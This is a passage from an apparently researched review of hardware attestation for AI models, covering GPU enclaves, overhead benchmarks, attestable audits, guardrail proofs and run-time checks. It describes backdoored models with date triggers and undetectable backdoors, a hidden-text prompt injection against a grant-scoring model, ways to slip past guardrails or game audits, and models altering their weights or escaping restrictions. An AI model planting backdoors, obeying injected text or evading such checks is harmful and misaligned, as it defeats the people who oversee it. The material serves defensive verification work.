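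*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) binds the evidence more tightly. Its software, which runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100, hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation, such as fine-tuning a model or answering a question. It adds the GPU's attestation token and has Intel's hardware sign the whole set. A verifier can then check one signed statement that these inputs produced these outputs on this combination of chips. The system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Its threat model excludes memory interposers and physical swapping of GPUs, and both matter when the owner is the adversary. With a stolen Intel key, an owner could sign such a statement using a GPU token borrowed from another computer, much as the TEE.fail team did.

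Nvidia's attestation service checks the two chips' evidence together, and a developer can withhold the key to the weights until both pass. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this check typically runs only once, at start-up, so it would not detect a weight that a fault in GPU memory altered afterwards.

Nertney and Mandakolathur state Nvidia's aims more broadly than its partners would, listing interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among the attacks that confidential computing should withstand. Nvidia controls the encryption on PCIe, but the DDR modules belong to the processor, and Intel and AMD treat attacks on them as out of scope.

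### Encrypted memory and isolated memory

Access rules stop unauthorised software from reading isolated memory, but the data in it is stored unencrypted, so someone who could probe the memory would read the weights directly. If the memory were encrypted, the same probe would yield only ciphertext.

| Component | Hopper H100 | Blackwell B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the processor | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
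| NVLink, the link between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Not applicable: the supported mode uses one GPU |
| GPU memory | Isolated, not encrypted | Isolated; probably not encrypted | Encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether the B200's memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a close relative of the B200, adds memory encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) describes memory on both Hopper and Blackwell as access-controlled but not encrypted, because encrypting every access would slow the chip too much. Nvidia's documents fit *CloakLM*'s account better. Release notes from Nvidia (2025) mention encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, but not for the B200.

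NVLink traffic is unencrypted on Hopper, according to Nvidia's release notes and white paper, although *CloakLM* describes the link as encrypted on both generations. A model split across several GPUs constantly sends intermediate results over these links, so an owner who managed to tap them could learn a good deal about the model or interfere with its results.

For an owner with a modest budget, the GPU's unencrypted memory is probably harder to attack than the processor's encrypted memory modules. The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked inside the same package as the GPU, so there is no slot in which to insert an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe very dense wiring, with a high risk of destroying the chip. Nvidia excludes this attack from its threat model.

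VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the encryption to every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported generations.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential computing slowed a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each job ran with and without protection on the same GPUs and disks. The paper did not test the protection's security, and Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential AI, which sells this kind of protection.

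| Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 1.7–2.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), long answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 13% |
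| The same training with 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | 24% |

With protection on, the GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but sending it a job takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, which accounts for much of the delay. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, the software sent about 185 jobs for each step of text generation, so the extra 12 microseconds or so per job added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Bundling the jobs removes most of this delay. In a small test program, it cut the slowdown per step from 141% to 4%.

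The 34–39% loss came instead from how the serving software copies each new piece of text back to the processor. Normally the GPU starts on the next piece during the copy, but confidential mode makes it wait for the copy to finish. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker cut the single-GPU loss to about 1%, so a buyer who tests protection with unmodified software may wrongly blame the hardware for the slowdown.

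Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It reduced NVLink bandwidth by about 10 to 18% and accounts for the slower training. Loading a model also takes longer, because the encrypted link carried between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 without protection. Loading 140 gigabytes of weights would therefore take 14 to 40 seconds instead of 3, a small addition for a server that seldom restarts.

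Nvidia got similar figures in its own test. With Qwen3.5-397B on B300s, protection reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the load and the length of the text. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, a 2% loss, which is near the low end of that range.

On Hopper, *Confidential LLM Inference* traced the main overheads to the same two sources, encrypted transfers and slower job launches. Hopper and Blackwell differ more when a model needs several GPUs. On the H100, an operator could leave NVLink traffic unencrypted or send it encrypted through the CPU, which is much slower. Blackwell encrypts traffic over NVLink itself with a moderate slowdown, so its main advantage is for models too large for one GPU.

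### Phones, vehicles and robots

An NPU in a phone or car usually shares a chip and main memory with the CPU. This leaves no exposed link between them, and one root of trust can cover both, so the NPU needs no separate attestation report. But the ordinary operating system normally controls the NPU and can access the memory that holds the weights.

An enclave that includes a neural processing unit (NPU) has to keep secure memory and tasks separate from ordinary ones. A hardware filter between the NPU and memory can check each request against a table of permitted addresses that only trusted software may change. On Arm chips with TrustZone, each request is also marked as coming from the secure or the normal world. The NPU has to clear its internal memory before switching between secure and ordinary tasks, or a game might read data left behind by a face-recognition model. Trusted software can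 hash the model and the NPU's instructions before loading them and add the hashes to the chip's attestation report.

Recent iPhones separate tasks in this way for Face ID. The neural engine resets between ordinary and secure jobs, and the secure jobs have their own encrypted memory. This protection already ships in iPhones, but Apple reserves it for its own functions, so an outside developer or inspector cannot use it for a model.

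More general designs are still at the research stage. Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 design for NPUs and a 2023 design for IPUs, which are AI accelerators made by Graphcore. They note that researchers can generally change such hardware more freely than Nvidia's GPUs. Neural networks' regular memory use also makes freshness easier to guarantee. A general-purpose processor needs a counter for every 64-byte line, as early SGX did. An NPU reads weights in large blocks and never changes them during inference, so one version number could cover the entire weights file. Only the intermediate results would need new version numbers, and those could also apply to large blocks. Guaranteeing freshness may therefore add much less overhead on a dedicated NPU than on a server processor.

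Robots seem to be further behind. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, has a Blackwell GPU, but according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, confidential computing works only on separate GPUs. Inspectors should therefore check the exact product rather than the chip generation. The missing protection matters more for robots and vehicles because they are harder to keep in a guarded room than servers are.

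### DeepAttest: a fingerprint in the weights

The enclave on a small device may lack the memory or speed to run the model, or even to hash it often. In 2019, for example, an Intel SGX enclave had 128 megabytes of memory, while ResNet-101, an image-recognition network, needed 189. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking only some of the weights.

The device's manufacturer fine-tunes a trained model with an extra loss term that pushes selected weights towards a secret pattern, which encodes a string of bits unique to that device. A network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, so the change need not reduce its accuracy. The device's enclave stores the bits and the secret needed to extract them. At start-up, and whenever a timer or the operating system triggers a check, the enclave copies the marked weights into its own memory, extracts the bits and compares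 them with the stored string. The model is stopped if even one bit differs.

Chen and colleagues wanted to let manufacturers control which models customers run on their devices. They tested the scheme on processors with SGX and on a simulated GPU, against attackers who replaced the whole model, tried to forge the fingerprint, or altered random blocks of memory.

A fingerprint of this kind is weaker than a hash as evidence that nobody has changed the model. Such schemes typically combine many weights into one number and read a bit from its sign. If changes to the weights lower the number from 0.8 to 0.5, the bit stays the same. The enclave also checks only the marked weights, so an owner who worked out which ones they are could leave them alone and retrain the rest. A hash of the full file would expose either change.

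The fingerprint check can also reject a model that behaves correctly. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's outputs, but it moves the marked weights to the wrong places. Researchers have since used such reordering to erase ownership watermarks hidden in weights. Against DeepAttest it would only cause a false alarm, because an attacker trying to fool DeepAttest wants to keep the fingerprint.

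DeepAttest's main advantage is that it ties a model to one device without a separate certificate. A manufacturer can now tie a model to a device more simply by signing the model's hash together with the device's identification number. For an inspector, hashing every block as it loads is better where the hardware can do it.

### Recomputing random samples

Many accelerators will never have an enclave mode. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, note that Nvidia's V100, A100 and RTX 4090 lack one and that owners replace GPUs slowly. One proposal is a separate guarantee processor that would monitor everything entering and leaving the accelerator, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists it among mechanisms without a working prototype. Alternatively, a CPU enclave can treat the GPU as untrusted and check its work by redoing a random part of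 it.

Suppose the GPU gives *k* false answers and the enclave independently rechecks each answer with probability *p*. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share checked | 1 false answer | 10 false answers | 50 false answers | 500 false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | More than 99.9% |

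Checking a sample of the GPU's answers, like spot-checking a weights file, soon exposes a different model but usually misses a single change. If the enclave checks 5% of the answers, it will miss a single false one 19 times out of 20. The GPU must also deliver each answer before the enclave chooses which ones to check, or the owner could falsify only the answers that won't be checked.

Ge and colleagues applied the idea to training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any person in its data. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out. In their system, the GPU does the heavy calculations, while the enclave keeps the official copy of the model, adds the noise and recomputes randomly chosen steps. For language models, this took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on a GPU. Training entirely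 inside the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

In the attacks tested, a company that forged fewer than 50 steps, less than 1% of the total for language models, gained little or no improvement. Fifty is therefore a sensible target for detection in that setting, though a cleverer attack might need fewer. That target does not apply to a machine that controls equipment, because one false command can do harm.

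The enclave also has to tolerate small rounding differences, because a GPU and a processor add numbers in different orders. An attacker who controls the GPU can hide small changes within that tolerance and repeat them at every step, so Ge and colleagues limit the running total of these differences. In a language model, one rounding difference can change a word and everything after it, so the enclave should not compare finished texts. It can instead take the GPU's text as given and check whether each word was a plausible choice for the approved model.

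Some operations allow a cheaper check than full recomputation. Chen and colleagues describe Slalom, a system that runs a network's matrix multiplications on an untrusted GPU and verifies them in an enclave with Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU claims that C = AB, the enclave picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. If *r* consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong result passes at most half the time, so 20 independent tests reduce the chance of missing it to about one in a million. Slalom can therefore check every matrix multiplication rather than a sample, but it has to move all the intermediate results into the enclave, which is slow. Chen and colleagues also point out that it does not detect weights altered before the calculation began, so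 the enclave needs to check their hash.

Recomputation suits an inspector better than a developer with secrets to protect, because the untrusted GPU processes the weights and the user's data unencrypted. Recomputation also depends on the processor's enclave. An owner who can break that enclave with a memory interposer could find out which answers it will check, or forge the results.

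## What a valid report proves about an AI model

An attestation report identifies a program, but users and inspectors usually have questions about the model, such as which weights produced an answer, which tests those weights passed, and whether a safety filter checked the result. They can seldom tell from the answers themselves. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists substitutions that save a provider money and that customers cannot detect from the text alone if the substitutions are rare. The provider might use a smaller model, round the weights to fewer bits, shorten the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), or send a stored answer to a similar earlier question.

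### The form of the claim

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, give the general form. A public program *f* runs in an enclave on an input *x* and, if needed, a secret *s*, and returns *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The platform then signs

σ = Sign(*sk*, *m* ‖ Hash(*x*, *r*))

where *m* is the measurement of *f*. The verifier checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published program, and recomputes Hash(*x*, *r*) from the question and the answer. If everything matches, *f* returned exactly this answer to exactly this question.

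On the inspected machine, *f* would be the inference program, *x* a request, *r* the answer and *s* the weights. Nothing in the signed data depends directly on *s*, so the report would show only that the approved program answered the request with some set of weights, possibly the wrong one.

A designer can close this gap in two ways. The program can hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the signed data, so that a verifier can compare it with the approved value without seeing the weights. Or the program can contain the approved hash and load only weights that match it, in which case *m* covers the weights indirectly. The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) uses the second method. Its measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights, settings and tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces for the model), and a loader checks the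 downloaded files against these hashes before the model starts. The second method is simpler for the verifier, but every new model requires a new approved program.

Publishing a hash can also reveal a short secret. Someone who suspects that a company uses one of a thousand likely system prompts can hash all thousand and look for a match. The program can prevent this by hashing the secret together with a random value and disclosing that value only to the people entitled to check the hash.

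### Which tests the model passed

A regulator may want evidence that the model in use today is the one that achieved a certain test score. This is awkward if the developer won't hand over the weights and the auditor won't hand over the questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a procedure in three steps:

1. If the model M is too large for the audit machine, an enclave makes a compressed version, M_q, whose weights use fewer bits. It signs the hashes of both.
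2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of all three to the result R.
3. The enclave that serves customers checks its own model against the published statements and stops if the hashes differ. With each answer it signs the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R.

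The statements go into a public transparency log. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use them after an accident to show that the model driving at the time had passed its audit.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. It answered 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

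| Set-up | Tokens (pieces of words) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Based on the prototype's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only a tenth, but required renting a machine at twice the price. The penalty should be far smaller on a GPU with an enclave mode, as Asad and Grunseid's measurements on Blackwell suggest.

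The compression step is the weakest part of the argument. The enclave's signature shows that somebody made M_q by compressing M, but the two can behave differently. M_q's exam score was 7.5 points lower than the 16-bit version's. A dishonest developer could look for a model that behaves well only when compressed, have M_q audited, and then serve M. An inspector should therefore insist on testing the version that people will use.

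A genuine score can also mislead if the developer chose it from several results. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on a public ranking site and then published the best result. Attestation would have confirmed that the score was genuine. The log would reveal the selection only if it recorded every audit that starts, including those the developer abandons.

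Schnabl and colleagues also assume that encrypted memory will stop physical attackers. Interposer attacks published later in 2025 have undermined that assumption for Intel and AMD processors, and the paper proposes extending the design to those processors.

### How the model was made

Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, PAL\*M, extends signed claims beyond tests to most of a model's history. It can attest that a program prepared a data set in a certain way, that training on that data produced a certain model, or that someone later fine-tuned or compressed the model. It can also attest test results, single answers and whole conversations. A verifier can link these claims through the signed hashes of their inputs and outputs and show, for example, that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on a particular data set.

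Training data is harder to verify than weights because a large data set won't fit in protected memory. The program instead reads records from an ordinary disk during training, usually in random order. The owner could alter a record after the program hashes the file but before it uses the record. Hashing each record as the program reads it solves this, but the chained hash used in measured boot would give a different result for every order.

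PAL\*M instead multiplies the hashes together, since the order of multiplication does not affect the product. For a data set with three records, the measurement is

h(d₁ ‖ 1) · h(d₂ ‖ 2) · h(d₃ ‖ 3) mod q

where *q* is a 2,048-bit prime number. The position number attached to each record exposes an attempt to return record 3 when the program asked for record 2. Each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds to process, which matters when the rest of the work is light.

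The table compares running times with and without these measurements on the same protected machine.

| Operation | Extra time, data in memory | Extra time, data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics on a collection of novels | Less than 0.1% | 74% |
| Training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 | Less than 0.1% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions | 2.6% | 13% |
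| A session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | Not applicable |
| Attesting a single prompt with Llama-3.1-8B | 198% | Not applicable |

The reported overhead of less than 11% for common operations is slightly understated, because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the longer total rather than by the original running time. The single prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15, and 27 of those seconds were spent hashing the 15-gigabyte model. A server that hashes its weights once and keeps them in protected memory could spread those 27 seconds over thousands of answers.

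Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, and found no attacks under a threat model that excludes physical ones.

### Which filter checked the answer

Many AI services pass answers through a guardrail, a separate program or model that blocks unsafe content. Customers normally have to trust the provider's claim that the guardrail is running. Jin and colleagues built a system to prove that the guardrail is running while keeping private the provider's agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser. In the general formula, *f* contains the public guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent, which is the secret *s*.

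Jin and colleagues put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a Nitro enclave and connected it to the messaging service Telegram. Chat users could ask for a signed report on an answer. To test the system, they simulated three kinds of alteration. Verification caught a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the report in all 100, and a changed answer in all 100. These results confirm that the software works as designed, as expected, since any change to hashed or signed data should cause a mismatch. None of the simulations tried to get unsafe content past an unmodified guardrail.

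The agent and its guardrails took 25 to 38% longer to run in the enclave. Signing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the very small machine that could run the agent without an enclave, which cost $0.0104 an hour. The agent needed a large machine because a Nitro enclave has to hold the operating system and all the software in memory, so the price increase would be smaller for a service that already used a large machine.

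The guardrails themselves performed much worse. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81% of false statements but also flagged many true ones. A valid report that Llama Guard checked an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is safe. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest provider can also test different wordings on a private copy until one passes.

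The prototype did not measure the weights of any model either. It used outside services to run both the agent's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard. The enclave's code determines which service receives each request, but the customer has to trust the service to run the named model. Running the guardrail's model inside the enclave would fix part of this problem, but it would require a GPU with an enclave mode.

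The provider loads its agent into the enclave after the measurement, so an agent that can run arbitrary commands might disable the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the provider, not executable code. They also warn against advertising proof of the guardrail as proof of safety.

### Secret questions and secret weights

Trask and colleagues applied some of these ideas in a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google kept the model's weights and part of the code secret, and MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, kept its questions secret. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) handled the encrypted questions and judged the answers. Singapore's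 AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The aim was to show that the procedure works, and the paper gives no scores.

Both sides wanted to run code that the other could not read in full. Google's code might contain a line that copies the questions out of the enclave, and the evaluator might not be able to see it. Trask and colleagues deal with this by breaking the code into elementary operations. A party may black out a passage if software in the enclave confirms that the passage calls only functions on an agreed list. These functions, such as matrix addition, cannot send data out. Each side then reviews what it can see, and the enclave runs the code only when both have approved it.

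Google could not apply this method to all of its code because replacing its own functions with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, some code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the list. Google also built the enclave's operating system and verified the report, so AVERI still had to trust the company not to cheat.

Even a perfect enclave would not protect the questions if Google could see the answers, because a model often repeats part of the question in its answer. In the Gemini test, the outputs were encrypted for AVERI. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) notes that models in enclaves can still leak sensitive inputs through their outputs, and adds a monitor that rewrites suspicious outputs.

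Trask and colleagues describe the technical overhead as minor, at less than 5%, and say legal agreements and code review took more effort. An earlier trial in 2024 used only GPT-2 and five rows of questions, so testing a commercial model on a closed benchmark is a substantial advance. The result would be more useful to the public if Google's ordinary service also attested that it runs the tested weights, as in the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' procedure.

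An ordinary launch measurement could not detect a model changing its own weights or escaping its restrictions, because the chip does not recompute the measurement while the model runs. It is therefore doubtful that an advanced model's attempt to do either would make the enclave's hash stop matching and halt the machine, as Trask and colleagues speculate.

### Approved weights with a backdoor

Even if the inspector knows that every answer comes from the approved weights, those weights may still contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. If the backdoor was already there when the weights were approved, the hash will still match.

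A backdoor's trigger can be as ordinary as a date. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Hubinger and colleagues in 2024 trained models to be helpful during testing and harmful when the system prompt gave a different year. *SilentCall* (2026) applies this to an agent that secretly sends data out once the system date reaches 2026. If the inspected machine had such a backdoor, it could pass every test on the first day and change its behaviour in the third month, while every hourly report remained valid and accurate.

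*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are cases where an inspector could not find a backdoor before approving the model. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell customers a way to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

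Their first construction works for any model and hides the backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid digital signature made with the company's secret key, so finding an input that exposes the difference is as hard as forging a signature. An inspector who can read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

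The other construction withstands even that inspector. Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h̃* a backdoored one. For every efficient test D that receives the complete weights,

|Pr[D(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[D(*h*) = 1]|

is too small to be useful, so D does hardly better than guessing. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. This proof covers only simple models, namely one type built on random features and networks with a single hidden layer.

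In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in types of image classifier that people actually use. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the attack lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof of undetectability also compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added, rather than with the original itself. Anyone with the original developer's hash could tell that somebody had changed the file.

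Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger form of secrecy for some deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would barely help a detector. The network must begin with a fixed layer of random numbers, its later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models do not begin with a fixed random layer. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. This could produce false matches in a recognition system, but it would not let the trainer choose any output at will. Bogdanov and colleagues also report Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn's observation that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider can produce stronger misleading inputs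 without the key.

For language models, the most encouraging result concerns poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who plants the trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of examples can repeat the training and learn it too, so training cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

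An inspector could not use this method on the first day, because it requires examples of the trigger, which usually become available only through adversarial testing or after an incident. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training.

Attested training could close some of those routes. If an enclave ran a known training program on measured data, any manual edit to the weights would cause a mismatch. The report would also have to show where the random numbers came from, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor by controlling only those numbers. They suggest that the verifier supply the numbers or that several servers generate them jointly. An attacker would then have to work mainly through the data, which the inspector could examine. A developer could produce this evidence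 for future models, but not for models it has already trained.

For existing models, inspectors have to rely on scanners. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that identified the general kind of input behind some triggers without ever activating them. For a backdoor that responds to two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character.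 Inspectors could use such clues to decide where to test further.

Scanning a model before approval is worthwhile because it is likely to catch careless attackers. But neither scanning nor a signed test score can certify a model whose developer is skilled and hostile.

### When behaviour changes but the weights do not

An honest set of weights can also behave very differently from one day to the next, depending on what surrounds it. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task. In the common method called LoRA, the machine uses

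W′ = W + BA

in place of an original table of weights W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B and A can together contain as few as 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The original file stays the same and so does its hash, but the model may have learned a new skill or lost its habit of refusing dangerous requests.

The verifier has to treat each of these surroundings according to how often it changes.

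| What shapes the answer | When it changes | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | With a new release | Hash on an approved list |
| Adapter | With a new task or customer | Its own hash, together with that of the weights |
| System prompt | Every few days or weeks | Hash on an approved list |
| Tools on the machine | With software updates | Hash of each tool's code |
| Tools that others run | At any time | Identity of the service, and a hash of each reply |
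| Memory and search index | After any task | Hash after each change, in a log |
| Request, date and retrieved documents | With every answer | Hash signed together with the answer |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines many of these hashes into one signed identity for an agent. The identity covers the agent's program, model, adapters, prompts and tools. Omega runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100. Starting a separate protected virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega puts many agents into one machine and isolates them from each other. It measures the hardware and basic software once, then measures only the parts that change. It also checks each agent's actions against a policy and records them in a log that exposes later edits.

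Omega assumes that a component behaves as measured once it has passed the check. A backdoor would violate this assumption. Omega's policy might still help, because it could block a forbidden action no matter what caused the model to attempt it.

Checks of this kind are easy to imitate without hardware. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before each run and blocks the run if any differ. In its simulation, the process that runs the agent also makes the comparison, and the result is unsigned. The check can catch a mistake or a limited intrusion, but an owner could edit the comparison. The system also does not check again when an agent passes a request to another office or organisation, where a different model may do the work.

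Documents are harder to handle than prompts because nobody can approve them in advance. Bicakci considers a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. An applicant might hide an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page. The score would then be wrong even though the model, scoring rules and system prompt all matched their approved hashes. Bicakci's system first removes invisible content. It then records hashes of the original file and the cleaned text, lists anything suspicious, and links these records to the signed score. An auditor who receives a complaint can then see the text the model received. The cleaning step will miss some hidden instructions, and it does not address visible text written to persuade the model.

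Memory is the hardest case because a controller that learns from its work is supposed to change. *Governable Individuals* (2026) notes that, for robots that keep learning, a new attestation after every change keeps the evidence current but doesn't preserve a lasting identity. After a thousand small changes, the verifier has a valid report for each one but no approved version to compare with the latest.

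*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) proposes identifying a robot by the hash of a manifest that does not cover what the robot learns, which is kept in a separate knowledge store. The hash stays the same as the robot learns, which makes record-keeping easier. But two robots with the same hash could handle the same object differently because one has learned from a bad experience or from false data that somebody planted.

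An inspector could check the robot's stored knowledge by rebuilding it. The robot derives this knowledge from a record of past events by a fixed rule, so the same events always give the same result. With a protected copy of the record, the inspector could rerun the rule and compare the hashes, much as a verifier replays a start-up log. A match would show that nobody had edited the knowledge directly. The inspector would still have to repeat the safety tests with that knowledge loaded to find out whether the controller is still safe, because the first-day tests used a controller that had not yet learned anything.

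## Detecting changes while the controller runs

A launch measurement never changes while the machine runs. If the inspected machine starts in January, its reports still carry the January hashes after an intruder rewrites a program in memory in March or a faulty memory cell alters a weight in April.

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe for testing a secret model, the enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the model's owner uploads the weights only after receiving the signed hash. The hash therefore cannot depend on the weights, and it would not change if the model later altered them. Trask and colleagues also warn that an administrator who could still log in might change the code after the enclave had issued the hash.

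### Measuring again after launch

Detecting changes to the weights while the controller runs requires a run-time measurement, in which a monitoring program would repeatedly hash the weights in memory, compare the result with the approved value, and stop the model if they differed. The model and the inference program must not be able to alter this monitor. Otherwise, whatever changed the weights could also change the check.

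The highest of the four privilege levels in AMD's protected virtual machines is a suitable place for a monitor. Software there can decide which memory the lower levels may read, write or execute. It could make the weights read-only, which would prevent changes to them rather than only detect them. But these permissions apply to the processor's memory, so they would not protect the copy in the GPU's memory from which a large model runs.

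Checking the weights of a 140-gigabyte model in GPU memory would take 14 to 40 seconds if the monitor could read them back as fast as a protected server loads them. A hashing program on the GPU would be faster, but an attacker who controlled the GPU's memory could alter that program as well.

Changes can also be made and reversed between checks. Suppose the monitor checks once an hour at a random moment, and the owner swaps in other weights for one minute. The monitor has about a 1 in 60 chance of catching the swap. If the owner does this every day for six months, the chance of at least one detection rises to about 95%. Periodic hashing is therefore likely to catch lasting or repeated changes but to miss a single brief one.

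*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report on arms control for military AI, proposes a "hashing device" that would occasionally hash a machine's code and broadcast the result to an observer. Nobody had built one at the time. The device would need its own connection to the machine's memory, because if it read the code through the operating system, an altered operating system could supply a saved copy of the approved version.

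### Bits flipped in GPU memory

Weights can change even if no program writes to them. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks and must be refreshed many times a second. Repeatedly reading one row of cells makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit there may flip before the next refresh. Researchers had known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in CPU memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate GPU, Nvidia's RTX A6000 workstation card, which has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

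The attacker needs only permission to run ordinary programs on a GPU that the victim also uses. The researchers tested four memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. They then arranged for the weights of image-recognition networks to be stored on those bits.

The damage depended on which bit of a weight flipped. The networks stored each weight as a 16-bit number of the form

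w = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f)

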